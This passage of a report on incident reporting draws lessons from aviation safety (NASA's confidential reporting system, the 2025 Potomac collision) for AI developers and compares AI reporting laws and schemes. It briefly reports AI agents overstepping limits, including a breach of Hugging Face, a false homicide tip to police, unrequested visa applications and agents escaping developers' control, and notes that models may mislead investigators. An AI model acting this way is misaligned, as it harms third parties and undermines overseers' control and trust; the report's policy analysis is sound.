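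The same can happen when one operator has already identified a fault. After the Concorde crash of 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them, even though two airlines flying the same rare aircraft would seem ideally placed to share lessons.

Evidence is mixed on whether firms learn more from severe accidents. The launch study found that the size of a failure affects how well an organisation learns from it, and a large failure is harder to ignore. But Morgan reports in *Learning From Failed Attempts* that Peter Madsen suggested drawing lessons from smaller, less costly mistakes. More severe past events were associated with fewer later events among airlines with few aircraft types, but with more among airlines with mixed fleets. Airlines that have severe accidents may simply have been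 less safe to begin with.

In the study of US plants, those with a more skilled workforce learned faster from spillovers, while spending on research did not affect how fast plants learned. A developer that wants to use other firms' incident reports may therefore need skilled people with time to read them.

### A working range, and how far it applies to AI

The only direct measurement of s is one third, for chips. Airlines with few aircraft types showed no measurable learning from industry experience, so s could be close to zero for some firms. Organised sharing could raise s, perhaps to a half, but that is a judgement. A range of 0 to 0.5, with a central value of one third, is defensible.

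A range of 0.1 to 0.5 for b is reasonable, with 0.3 as a fairly generous central value. The chip figure of about 0.32 may be too high, because *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* found smaller learning effects, also in memory chips, after accounting for firms making several products at once. The reactor figure of 0.55 includes the effects of regulation and better equipment, so values above 0.5 have little support. The transplant result shows that a rate may not fall at all in the short run, and the lower limit of 0.1 is again a judgement.

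The table applies these ranges to an industry that grows from five developers to fifteen, assuming that each new developer adds its own work and that firms start sharing incidents only as the industry grows. It shows accidents as a multiple of the total with five developers.

| Learning exponent | s = 0 | s = 1/3 | s = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.1 | 3.00 | 2.52 | 2.44 |
| b = 0.3 | 3.00 | 1.78 | 1.61 |
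| b = 0.5 | 3.00 | 1.26 | 1.06 |

Accidents rise in every case, though by only 6% with the most favourable values. If the firms were already sharing before the growth, accidents would rise by 84% even with b and s both at 0.5.

These figures are weaker evidence for AI than for the industries they come from, because nobody has estimated b or s from AI incidents. The spillover share is probably low for faults that arise in training, but it could be well above a third for faults in shared software or in the way developers confine agents. The chip studies also found that learning is fastest early in a product's life. That favours an industry that releases models often, if lessons from one model still apply to the next.

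In the airline results, the airlines that benefited from the industry's experience were mostly large ones with varied fleets, while the smaller airlines had higher accident rates. If AI follows the same pattern, established developers would gain the most from shared reports and newcomers the least, even though newcomers have the most to learn. A single value of s for the whole industry would then overstate how much sharing can help.

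A low incident rate may also be a poor guide to the risk of a serious accident. Before 1980, Three Mile Island 1 had the lowest outage risk of all 47 reactors, but it had the same cooling-system valve flaw that played a major part in the meltdown of the reactor next to it. Its operator could not have found the danger from the plant's good record, but a report of the same valve failing at another plant could have revealed it.

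## Collect failures in confidence and turn them into fixes: the aviation method

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) jet bound for Dulles Airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared Flight 514 for its approach 44 miles from the airport. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, the captain concluded from his chart that he could go down to 1,800 feet ("Eighteen hundred is the bottom," he said), and the crew began to descend. That height was safe only on a later part of the approach, and the minimum where they were was 3,400 feet.

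Six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had recently started an internal programme that let crews report safety problems anonymously. Its pilots reported the confusing chart, and the airline warned its other pilots. The FAA also learned of the incident, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). But there was no accepted way to get the warning quickly to pilots at other airlines.

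The NTSB also criticised the FAA, which had known for several years that pilots misunderstood the terms controllers used but had not resolved the problem. The crash therefore exposed failures to pass on a warning and to act on a known fault. The reporting system that followed dealt mainly with passing on warnings.

In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential reporting programme that would not punish the people who used it. But the FAA also enforces aviation law, so a pilot who reported a mistake would be confessing to the agency that could suspend their licence. In August the FAA agreed to hand the programme to NASA, which had no enforcement powers over pilots. According to NASA's history, NASA was chosen for its neutrality, and the idea of a national system took many years of effort to win the industry's trust. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA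 pays for it and grants the immunity, while NASA sets the policy and runs it.

### What happens to a report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes reporting his own mistake to NASA. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter the controlled airspace around a busy airport when he had been told to stay out, and he clipped a corner of it. No harm followed, and without his report nobody would have had much reason to study the case. He writes that he filed it because NASA had no interest in assigning blame, his identity was protected, and filing promptly gave him limited immunity.

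Anyone involved in aviation can file a report with ASRS. Of the 8,846 reports it received in February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, air traffic controllers 266 and mechanics 260, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Dispatchers, military personnel and others sent the rest.

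The immunity is a safe harbour, meaning a legal promise that the authorities will not use a report made in good faith to punish the reporter. Federal rules forbid the FAA to use ASRS reports in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes, which the programme does not cover. When the FAA learns of a violation in another way, such as from radar, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension only if the pilot acted inadvertently, sent the report to NASA within ten days, and has not been found in violation in the previous five years.

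Airlines run similar schemes for their own staff, who can also use them to send reports to ASRS. A committee of managers, union representatives and safety regulators decides whether to accept each report. According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report must be timely and detailed enough for an outsider to evaluate, and the committee rejects cases that appear to involve gross negligence, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood.

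When a report reaches NASA, a specialist reads it and removes anything that could identify the reporter, but keeps the details of the incident. If it describes an urgent hazard, the staff alert an organisation that can act on it, such as an airport or the FAA. They also merge reports of the same event and add standard codes, so that a researcher can find, say, every near miss involving a helicopter.

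ASRS issued 36 alerts in February 2026. Thirteen concerned airport facilities or procedures, eight concerned air traffic control and five concerned aircraft or their equipment. Earlier alerts covered problems such as a failing part in the autopilot of an early Boeing 747 and ambiguous taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana. In each alert, NASA asks the recipient to evaluate the problem and perhaps correct it, but cannot order a correction.

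The most useful reports, with identities removed, go into a public database that holds cases from 1988 onwards. NASA also publishes excerpts with commentary in *CALLBACK*, a free monthly bulletin that is read about 1.5 million times a year. Any pilot, mechanic or rival airline can use the lesson without knowing who supplied it. Accascina recommends that the groups now wanting to copy ASRS for AI also keep reports confidential and make the lessons public.

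By 1996 ASRS had processed 338,000 reports without breaching any reporter's confidentiality, according to NASA. It has now received over 2.3 million, and more than 10,000 arrive in a typical month, compared with 2,568 in March 1996. That month, cabin crew, mechanics, military personnel and everyone else who wasn't a pilot or controller sent 33 reports in total, and NASA was looking for ways to get more. Flight attendants alone now send about 40 times as many. The wider range of reporters may matter more than the growth in volume, because a mechanic sees different faults from a pilot.

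Alerts have not grown as quickly as reports. ASRS issued about one alert for every 135 reports in its first 20 years and about one for every 350 since. This could mean that more reports now concern hazards the authorities already know about, or that pilots file more minor cases to protect themselves. It could also mean that staff have less time for each report, since 10,000 a month is nearly 500 every working day.

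NASA credits ASRS with a large part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight. It also credits ASRS with helping to develop crew resource management, which trains crews to work together and speak up about errors. NASA says the number of accidents the system has prevented is unknowable. The case for ASRS therefore rests on particular hazards that were found and corrected, which are good evidence that it helps but give little indication of how much.

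### Why the number of reports cannot measure safety

Reports to American aviation's confidential reporting scheme have more than tripled since 1996, while flying has become much safer by any direct measure. A rise in reports therefore doesn't necessarily mean more danger. It can mean more incidents, more people willing to report, or more people who know the scheme exists.

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. Reports to a scheme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation, an American industry body, dropped from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and regulatory violations among them from six to none. The foundation suggested that flying might have become safer or that winter weather and holiday traffic had raised the earlier figures, but it cautioned that employees might have been reporting less. AIN (2025), an aviation news publication, thought reduced reporting was the more likely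 explanation because other schemes, including ASRS, were still receiving many reports.

Researchers cannot calculate incident rates from ASRS reports because the reports do not provide a reliable count of events. Reporting is voluntary, so an unknown share of incidents never reaches NASA. Several people may report the same incident, and the public database holds only some of the reports NASA receives. NASA also warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports. A pilot may misjudge how close another aircraft came or leave out an embarrassing detail.

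Radar records around Reagan National Airport, in Washington, show how large the gap between reports and events can be. The ASRS database holds 33 reports of close calls there between aeroplanes and helicopters from 1988 to 2024, or 0.9 a year. Radar data from 2018 to early 2025 show an average of 5.6 encounters a month in which a helicopter on either of two nearby routes came within 500 feet of an airliner. Not every encounter was dangerous, and the periods differ, but nobody could have worked out the number of encounters from the number of reports, or the reverse. The 33 reports are useful because they explain how the close calls they describe happened.

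### Choosing which fixes to make

According to a presentation by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, American aviation in the 1990s had many proposals for making flying safer but no reliable way to choose between them. A White House commission called for a five-fold cut in the fatal accident rate but did not rank the possible measures. A second commission, chaired by former congressman Norman Mineta, recommended that government and industry combine their separate safety programmes into one plan. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) took on that job in 1997.

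CAST included aircraft and engine makers, airline associations, unions of pilots and controllers, the FAA, NASA and the Department of Defense, with the NTSB as an observer. According to a second ICAO presentation, its members decided by consensus and made voluntary commitments. They studied past accidents, estimated how many of them each proposed measure would have prevented, and put the most effective measures first.

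To see how such a ranking works, suppose ten past crashes killed 1,000 people. Four aircraft flew into high ground, killing 500; three went out of control, killing 300; and three ran off runways, killing 200. A warning device that would have prevented 80% of the collisions with high ground scores 400 lives. Training that would have prevented half the losses of control scores 150, and runway improvements that would have worked 60% of the time score 120. The device ranks first unless it costs far more than the others.

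The scores of two measures can't just be added together when they address some of the same accidents. If better charts would also have prevented half the collisions with high ground, and the two measures fail independently, together they would have prevented 90% of the collisions, not 130%. Once airlines have fitted the device, the charts would save only 50 lives instead of 250. An industry that acted on each incident report separately would miss this overlap and spend heavily on problems it had already mostly solved.

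This kind of ranking relies on past accidents, so a hazard that has caused a hundred near misses but no deaths scores nothing unless analysts add it another way. This weakness became more serious as crashes grew rarer, and NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, described CAST as moving beyond its "historic" approach. The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) helps fill the gap with data from ordinary flights. MITRE, a non-profit contractor, collects employee reports and flight recordings from airlines, removes the companies' identities and returns combined results so that each airline can compare its safety data with the others'. ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

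CAST is voluntary, but FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identified, and may monitor an airline more closely if it has not, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. This pressure comes from the regulator, whereas in American nuclear power the operators also inspect one another. CAST and similar teams have since moved into a new body, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, to bring their data and decisions together, according to SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*.

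The FAA says the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. CAST's original goal was an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate by 2007. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because only the risk of death takes into account how many people each crash kills. The US has few airline crashes, so one large accident in the final years would have changed the 83% figure considerably.

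NHTSA credits the fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Some of these are hard to separate from CAST's work, because a measure CAST ranked highly might also become a regulation or standard equipment on new aircraft. Others had started long before. More than 20 years before CAST existed, the loss of Flight 514 prompted calls for equipment that warns crews of high ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

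Worldwide, the risk of dying on a commercial flight has fallen by about 7% a year since the late 1960s. If American flights would have followed that trend without CAST, their risk in 2008 would have been about 48% of its 1998 level. It was 17%, about two thirds lower. CAST probably deserves credit for at most this difference, because it also includes any extra effect of American regulation and luck. But the worldwide trend isn't a clean comparison, since it includes American flights and CAST promoted its measures abroad.

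### A rate that fell faster than traffic grew

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the worldwide figures in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) by dividing passengers killed in accidents and attacks by boardings. MIT News summarises the paper in *Study*. The last column of the table multiplies each period's rate by four billion, the number of passengers on scheduled flights in 2017 according to Barnett's *Airline Safety* (2019).

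| Period | One death per | Deaths at that rate among four billion passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | 11,400 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 5,300 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 3,100 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 1,500 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 510 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 290 |

Only seven people died in 2017, far fewer than any of these rates implies. A single year is weak evidence, because one crash can dominate its total. In 2024, 238 passengers died, 175 of them in the crash of a Jeju Air Boeing 737 that December, according to the aviation data company Cirium.

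Total deaths fell as well as the rate, even though far more people were flying. About 1,000 passengers a year typically died before 2000. Cirium's average was 680 a year in the following decade, 304 in 2010–2019 and about 137 in the five years to 2024. Reduced flying during the pandemic lowered only the latest average.

Aviation shows that an industry can expand for decades and still have fewer deaths. A 7% annual fall in the rate offsets traffic growth of about 7.5% a year. If the number of AI developers tripled and each one's accident rate fell by 7% a year, the industry total would take about 15 years to return to its starting level. If the tripling took only three years, the total would therefore stay above that level for about 12 years afterward.

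The total improvement is also much larger than the learning curves in the previous sections would predict. Passengers were about 39 times safer in 2018–2022 than in 1968–1977. With a learning exponent of 0.3, a 39-fold fall in risk requires about 200,000 times as much experience, and even with 0.5 it requires about 1,500 times as much. Air travel has grown far less than that. Either aviation learns from its experience much faster than the industries those exponents came from, or most of the gain came from something else.

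Barnett suggests several causes, including collision-avoidance systems and other new technology, extensive training, and the work of the FAA and the NTSB. A collision-avoidance system protects an aircraft even if its crew has never read about another crew's near miss. Reports and shared data probably influenced all of these causes, but nobody has measured by how much.

The gap in safety between countries is another reason to doubt that publishing lessons is enough. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their safety record. In 2018–2022, the worst group had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the best. The worst group's rate was roughly one death per 2.2 million boardings, which the world had reached by 1998–2007. Anyone in these countries with an internet connection can search the ASRS database and read *CALLBACK*. Their safety also roughly doubled over the latest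 period, but Barnett points out that in theory they could catch up faster by applying lessons from elsewhere. They may lack the money, equipment or strong regulators to do so.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

CAST's next goal was to halve the risk of death in US commercial aviation between 2010 and 2025. On 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines jet flying for American Airlines collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Skores and Muntean (2026) report that it was the country's deadliest commercial aviation accident in more than 20 years.

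The jet was about to land on runway 33, and its path crossed a helicopter route along the river. Helicopters there were limited to 200 feet, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Even at 200 feet, a helicopter above the eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent path, and the gap shrank if the helicopter flew farther out over the water. The route had no fixed side boundaries, so a helicopter could be well inside it and still dangerously close to a landing jet.

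Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see airliners and keep clear of them. The Army instructor twice said he had the jet in sight and asked to keep his own distance from it, and the controller agreed both times. Cockpit recordings show the crew did not know a collision was coming. In the last seconds the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words. A blocked radio message had also led Accascina into the wrong airspace.

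Before the accident, ASIAS, the FAA and others had data on this hazard. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport handled 944,179 commercial flights. In 15,214 cases, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Most of the 15,214 were probably routine, because the rules allowed aircraft to pass this close when a pilot had the other aircraft in view. The 85 closer encounters, about two a month, were harder to dismiss as routine.

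Pilots and controllers had also reported the problem, as the NTSB's counts show.

| Source of reports | Period | Reports concerning the airport | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline staff, voluntary | February 2020 – October 2024 | 16,116 | 85 |
| Controllers, voluntary | January 2011 – August 2023 | 520 | 26 |
| Controllers, mandatory | March 2013 – March 2024 | 172,518 | 90 |
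| ASRS | 1988 – 2024 | not given | 33 |

Some of these reports probably describe the same events. Close calls with helicopters made up about one in 190 of the airline staff's reports and one in 1,900 of the controllers' mandatory ones, so an analyst reading them in order could easily have missed the pattern, but anyone who searched for it could have seen it. Some reports came close to describing the later accident. One pilot landing on runway 33 told ASRS that a helicopter's crew had confirmed they could see his aircraft and then appeared to turn into its path. In April 2024, another pilot reported flying about 300 feet above a helicopter without any warning from controllers, and suggested better separation between river traffic and helicopters.

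The usual safety statistics were misleading. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Flights near the airport triggered 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the system gives no such instructions below 900 feet, so these figures left out the airspace where the accident happened. The jet's crew heard only a general warning of nearby traffic, about 19 seconds before the collision. ASIAS data had shown some risk further along the river but could not show it close to the runway.

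The FAA also had software to identify risky encounters from radar. It flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions. The reviewers were mainly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chair's testimony to Congress. The rules allowed relying on pilots to see one another, so a compliance review was unlikely to find fault with that practice. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close" and did not routinely total the radar data.

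Some of the organisations involved could not have found the danger from the information they had. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, although the Department of Defense belonged to CAST. The Army did not collect safety data from its helicopters in flight, and pilots in the brigade that flew the route had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. PSA Airlines did take part, but it could not see the radar data on close encounters, and its own submissions took three to six months to appear in the results. The helicopter operators were mostly unaware that their aircraft had been setting off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures once it found out. This is a small example, but it is unusually direct evidence that a firm will act when it learns of its own part in an incident.

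Lack of information does not fully explain the accident. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A working group of controllers from the airport's tower then proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members of the group recalled that senior managers never explained why the proposal was not adopted. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its charting rules reserved such markings for hazards on the ground. The accident happened more than 11 years after the near miss, a far longer delay than any considered earlier for AI developers, and for most of that time the people who could have moved the route knew about the proposal.

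The NTSB adopted its final findings in January 2026, at a meeting where Homendy said that "for years, no one listened." The probable cause included the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route and the available data regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations. The NTSB also blamed the wider air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots seeing one another. Other causes included the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the workload of a controller handling both helicopters and airliners, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots understood the errors in their altimeters. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the lack of effective data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

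The working group had identified the danger before the crash, although 85 alarming cases are easier to pick out afterward, and many other airports must have unusual clusters in their data that never lead to an accident. The analysis was not especially difficult, since ASIAS supplied its figures in the days and weeks after the collision. By 11 March the NTSB had called for urgent limits on the route.

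Fear of punishment seems to have been a bigger factor among managers and specialists than among tower controllers. Controllers told investigators that they felt comfortable using their confidential reporting programme, but some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and one specialist would speak to the NTSB only after she had retired. Protecting people who file reports does not necessarily protect the people inside an organisation who later argue for acting on those reports.

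Confidentiality also limited what investigators and researchers could learn. Airlines contribute to ASIAS because it keeps their data private, and its rules restrict even accident investigators. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may ask only for information about specific airline accidents, the ASIAS board must approve each request, and the NTSB cannot publish what it receives without the board's consent. In this investigation, it received only broad summaries of the airline and controller reports. Safety researchers who might have found the pattern before the accident had no access to the pooled reports.

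The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of all such encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved in a near miss. Radar already records these encounters, so publishing them would not depend on pilots reporting their own mistakes in confidence.

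## Set up reporting channels for AI developers

Outsiders have no independent view of what AI agents do inside a developer's test environment, so they learn of most failures only if the developer tells them. Whoever sets up a reporting channel must decide what counts as an incident, who reports it, to whom, how fast, how much stays confidential and what happens next. By November 2026, at least eight channels for AI existed or had been proposed, and they answer these questions differently.

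The right design for a reporting channel depends on what the information is for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions uses such as preventing repeat incidents, finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurance. An insurer may need only a reliable count of failures, but an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know the cause. A channel can therefore keep a government well informed without giving other developers what they need to prevent similar incidents.

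### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms that AI systems have caused, such as deepfake fraud and a camera system reading the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate. Sean McGregor began work on it in 2018 because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. Its editors rely on public reports, so failures that developers keep private never appear in it.

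Laws set a much higher threshold for reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires them to report "critical safety incidents". These include a model escaping its developer's control, or someone stealing or tampering with its weights, if death or injury results. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The only kind that requires no harm is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent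 risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which concerns critical harms from the largest models, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that the act identifies risky models by the money and computing power spent on training them, and would instead consider how independently a system acts, which tools it can use and where people deploy it. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

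The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include failures that lead to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, to breaches of fundamental rights, or to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms.

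Three American agencies took a different approach in October 2026 with their joint guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, which helps to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The guidance uses the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, "super intelligence" (SI). It defines an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The guidance treats actions that follow an attacker's hidden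 instructions as instructed, so a successful attack of that kind is not in itself a control incident.

The federal definition is based on loss of control, whereas those in the laws are based mainly on harm. Anthropic's 20 visa applications look like a full control incident under the guidance, as Hoefer notes, but they would be at most a near miss under a harm-based definition. Near misses counted under the two definitions can't be added together. The agencies have also left a common severity scale for future work.

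The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) has the most specific list of reportable incidents. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published the draft in August 2026 on behalf of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. Members would report any case where an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it isn't authorised to. They would also report certain near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the duty applies regardless of intent, even if the agent acted as though the target were a simulation.

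### The Hugging Face breach under each set of rules

California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold under SB 53. The breach caused no known injuries and no known damage close to $1 billion. Only the law's clause on deception might have applied, and it is quite debatable whether that clause covers a break-in that began during a security test. The clause also requires a materially greater catastrophic risk, which would be hard to apply to a single breach.

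OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. New York's act was not yet in force. The breach fits the definition of a control incident in federal guidance, but that guidance is voluntary and appeared three months later. SAFE's draft would have given OpenAI four business days to file a confidential report, but Cybersecurity Dive pointed out in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance.

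Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced its part in it, so victims can be the first to report an incident. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the chain of deployment, because the original developer cannot see what happens to models that anyone can download and run. The federal guidance asks developers to open channels for outsiders to report incidents to them.

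Singapore's proposed pilot would go further in this direction. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that governments and businesses encounter serious failures as users of AI, and that these failures may not trigger existing reporting rules. Participating countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. Participation could remain voluntary, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*.

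| Channel | What counts | First deadline | Who receives the report | What other developers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms in the real world | None | The public | Public case records |
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, dangerous deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | State emergency office | Annual anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical harms | 72 hours | New state AI office | Annual report |
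| EU AI Act and code | Serious harm, disruption or cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office | No routine sharing |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance (voluntary) | Control incidents and near misses | As other laws require | NIST and NSA, and affected parties | Lessons from the developer concerned |
| White House demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials | Not settled |
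| SAFE (draft) | Unauthorised access, leaks, some near misses | 4 business days | SAFE, in confidence | Recommended controls and some reports |
| Singapore's pilot (proposed) | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed | Participating countries | Shared lessons |

### How fast a report must travel

Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers the incident, and discovery can take longer than reporting. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, Hoefer reports, and the police criticised the delay. A 72-hour limit would have made little difference because most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip.

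A report prevents repeats only once other developers have acted on it. SAFE's draft calls for a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate, and an update on remediation within 90. In the earlier example, each of fifteen developers would run into the same flaw once every two years on average. If the others install a fix 90 days after the first failure, they should expect about 1.6 repeats between them. If the 30-day report were enough for them to protect themselves, they should expect about 0.6. But if the first firm takes two months to notice the failure and the fix then takes 90 days, they should expect about 2.6.

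Shortening the reporting deadline from California's 15 days to New York's three would save at most 12 days, which would prevent about 0.2 repeats of the failure in this example. Noticing the failure two months sooner would prevent about one. Better monitoring inside each developer may therefore help its rivals more than a stricter deadline would.

The White House has set the shortest deadline. In October, its Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure, and it also told developers to remedy any harm quickly. It called both a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios. The article does not say how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident.

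A few days later the group asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. In early November Hoefer said parts of the government were still building the necessary systems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, also listed the sharing of incident information as future work. The demand for immediate disclosure therefore came before there was a settled way to comply.

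### Which channels send lessons back

SAFE and the AI Incident Database are the channels designed most directly to teach other developers. The database is open to everyone, but public reports seldom contain the technical detail engineers need to prevent a repeat. SAFE would compare confidential reports, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and recommend shared controls. It might also publish reusable tests, detection rules and model configurations for other firms, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

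These tools would suit some failures better than others. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that there is often no patch for an agent failure, because the same model may behave differently the next time. He expected near misses to be the most valuable reports, since an agent that probes a boundary and fails does not make the news. With a shared test, other developers could at least check whether their own agents try the same thing.

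Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who reported his own mistake to NASA, has two objections to SAFE's draft. The first is that governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers", so no public body would act as a neutral intermediary, as NASA does. He also worries that companies could withhold lessons to protect their reputations, citing safety as the reason. He would allow exceptions to publication only if they were narrow and time-limited, and he would not let the company involved decide on them alone.

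The legal channels mainly inform governments. California's emergency office must publish an annual anonymised summary, but the reporting threshold excluded the Hugging Face breach, so the office may have little to summarise. The EU rules require neither routine sharing nor independent investigations. According to National Law Review, the federal guidance asks developers to notify affected organisations and to share lessons with other model developers and with evaluation and infrastructure suppliers. It also invites developers to report voluntarily to NIST and the NSA, which would help other developers only if the agencies passed on what they learned.

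In September 2026, GovAI made seven recommendations that address many of these gaps. It proposed extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommended independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it, rules on which data developers must preserve, and pilots of safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Developers would have to plan fixes, with follow-up to make sure they carry them out and that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

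Following up on fixes is as important as collecting more reports. Staff at Reagan National Airport reported the danger from helicopters for years, but the people who could have moved the route did not. Among the AI channels, SAFE's 90-day update on remediation comes closest to this kind of follow-up, but it is only the company's own account of what it has fixed.

One objection to mandatory reporting of near misses is the volume of paperwork. OpenAI told California investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If fifteen developers each reported 80 cases, that would make 1,200 reports, fewer than ASRS receives in a week. But each report would take far longer to analyse than a pilot's account. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions for the July breach alone.

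Investigators also can't rely on a model's own explanation of what it did. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, can give it an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. The federal guidance advises developers to have people verify key facts and to cross-check them with models from a different family.

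Independent investigation currently depends on contracts. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The groups will get access to internal models, data and staff, and OpenAI said the work also supports its commitments under September's White House accord. This is more access than outsiders usually get, but assessments arranged with the company don't guarantee an independent inquiry after the next accident.

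### Whether to protect companies that report

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains why companies have not joined his database as he had hoped. Plaintiffs need a record of harm to win damages, and courts can order a company to hand it over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly two thousand similar suits were awaiting the result. McGregor says many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

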